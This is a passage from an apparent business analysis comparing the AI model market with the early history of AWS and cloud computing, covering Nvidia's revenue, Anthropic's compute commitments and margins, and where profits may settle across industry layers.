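There is no sign yet of this happening to Nvidia, whose revenue rose 20% in one quarter. Anthropic's commitments also suggest several more years of building. About $447 billion of them fall before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of $39 billion a year. But some of the committed money will go to Nvidia's competitors, including Google, whose chips Anthropic leases. Anthropic also has a small team designing its own chips.

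The first years of AWS are a reason not to read too much into the current figures. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the market for these models is about as old as EC2 was in 2010. Amazon didn't publish AWS's profits until 2015, and Matt Garman, who now runs AWS, told Stratechery that in the early days it took a long time to explain why a bookseller would rent out computers. A breakdown of the cloud market in 2010 could not have included Snowflake or Databricks, which people now cite as its great independent successes, because neither company existed yet.

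AI has grown much faster than the cloud did, so after four years it may be at a later stage than the cloud was. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is already more than a third of AWS's, and Garman said that customers now understand what he is selling far more quickly. Fast growth also means that model developers leave a market to others for less time before entering it themselves. Anthropic released Claude Code about two years after Cursor launched, when Cursor was still a small company.

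The history of the cloud also gives only limited support to TBR's prediction. Applications grew faster than infrastructure between 2003 and 2023, but infrastructure still had about 60% of the revenue in 2023. Twenty years after EC2 opened, AWS makes large profits, while Snowflake still reports a loss. New companies in the upper layers became very valuable without taking the profit away from the cloud providers.

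Nvidia's position has no close match in the history of cloud computing. AWS began by renting out ordinary computers, and it became the famous success, not the companies that made their parts. If competition lowers chip prices, the saving could go to cloud providers, model developers or customers, depending on how much competition there is at each level. Anthropic's 85% gross margin suggests that model developers can currently charge well above the cost of running their models, but its price cuts suggest that they already have to share some of that margin with their customers.
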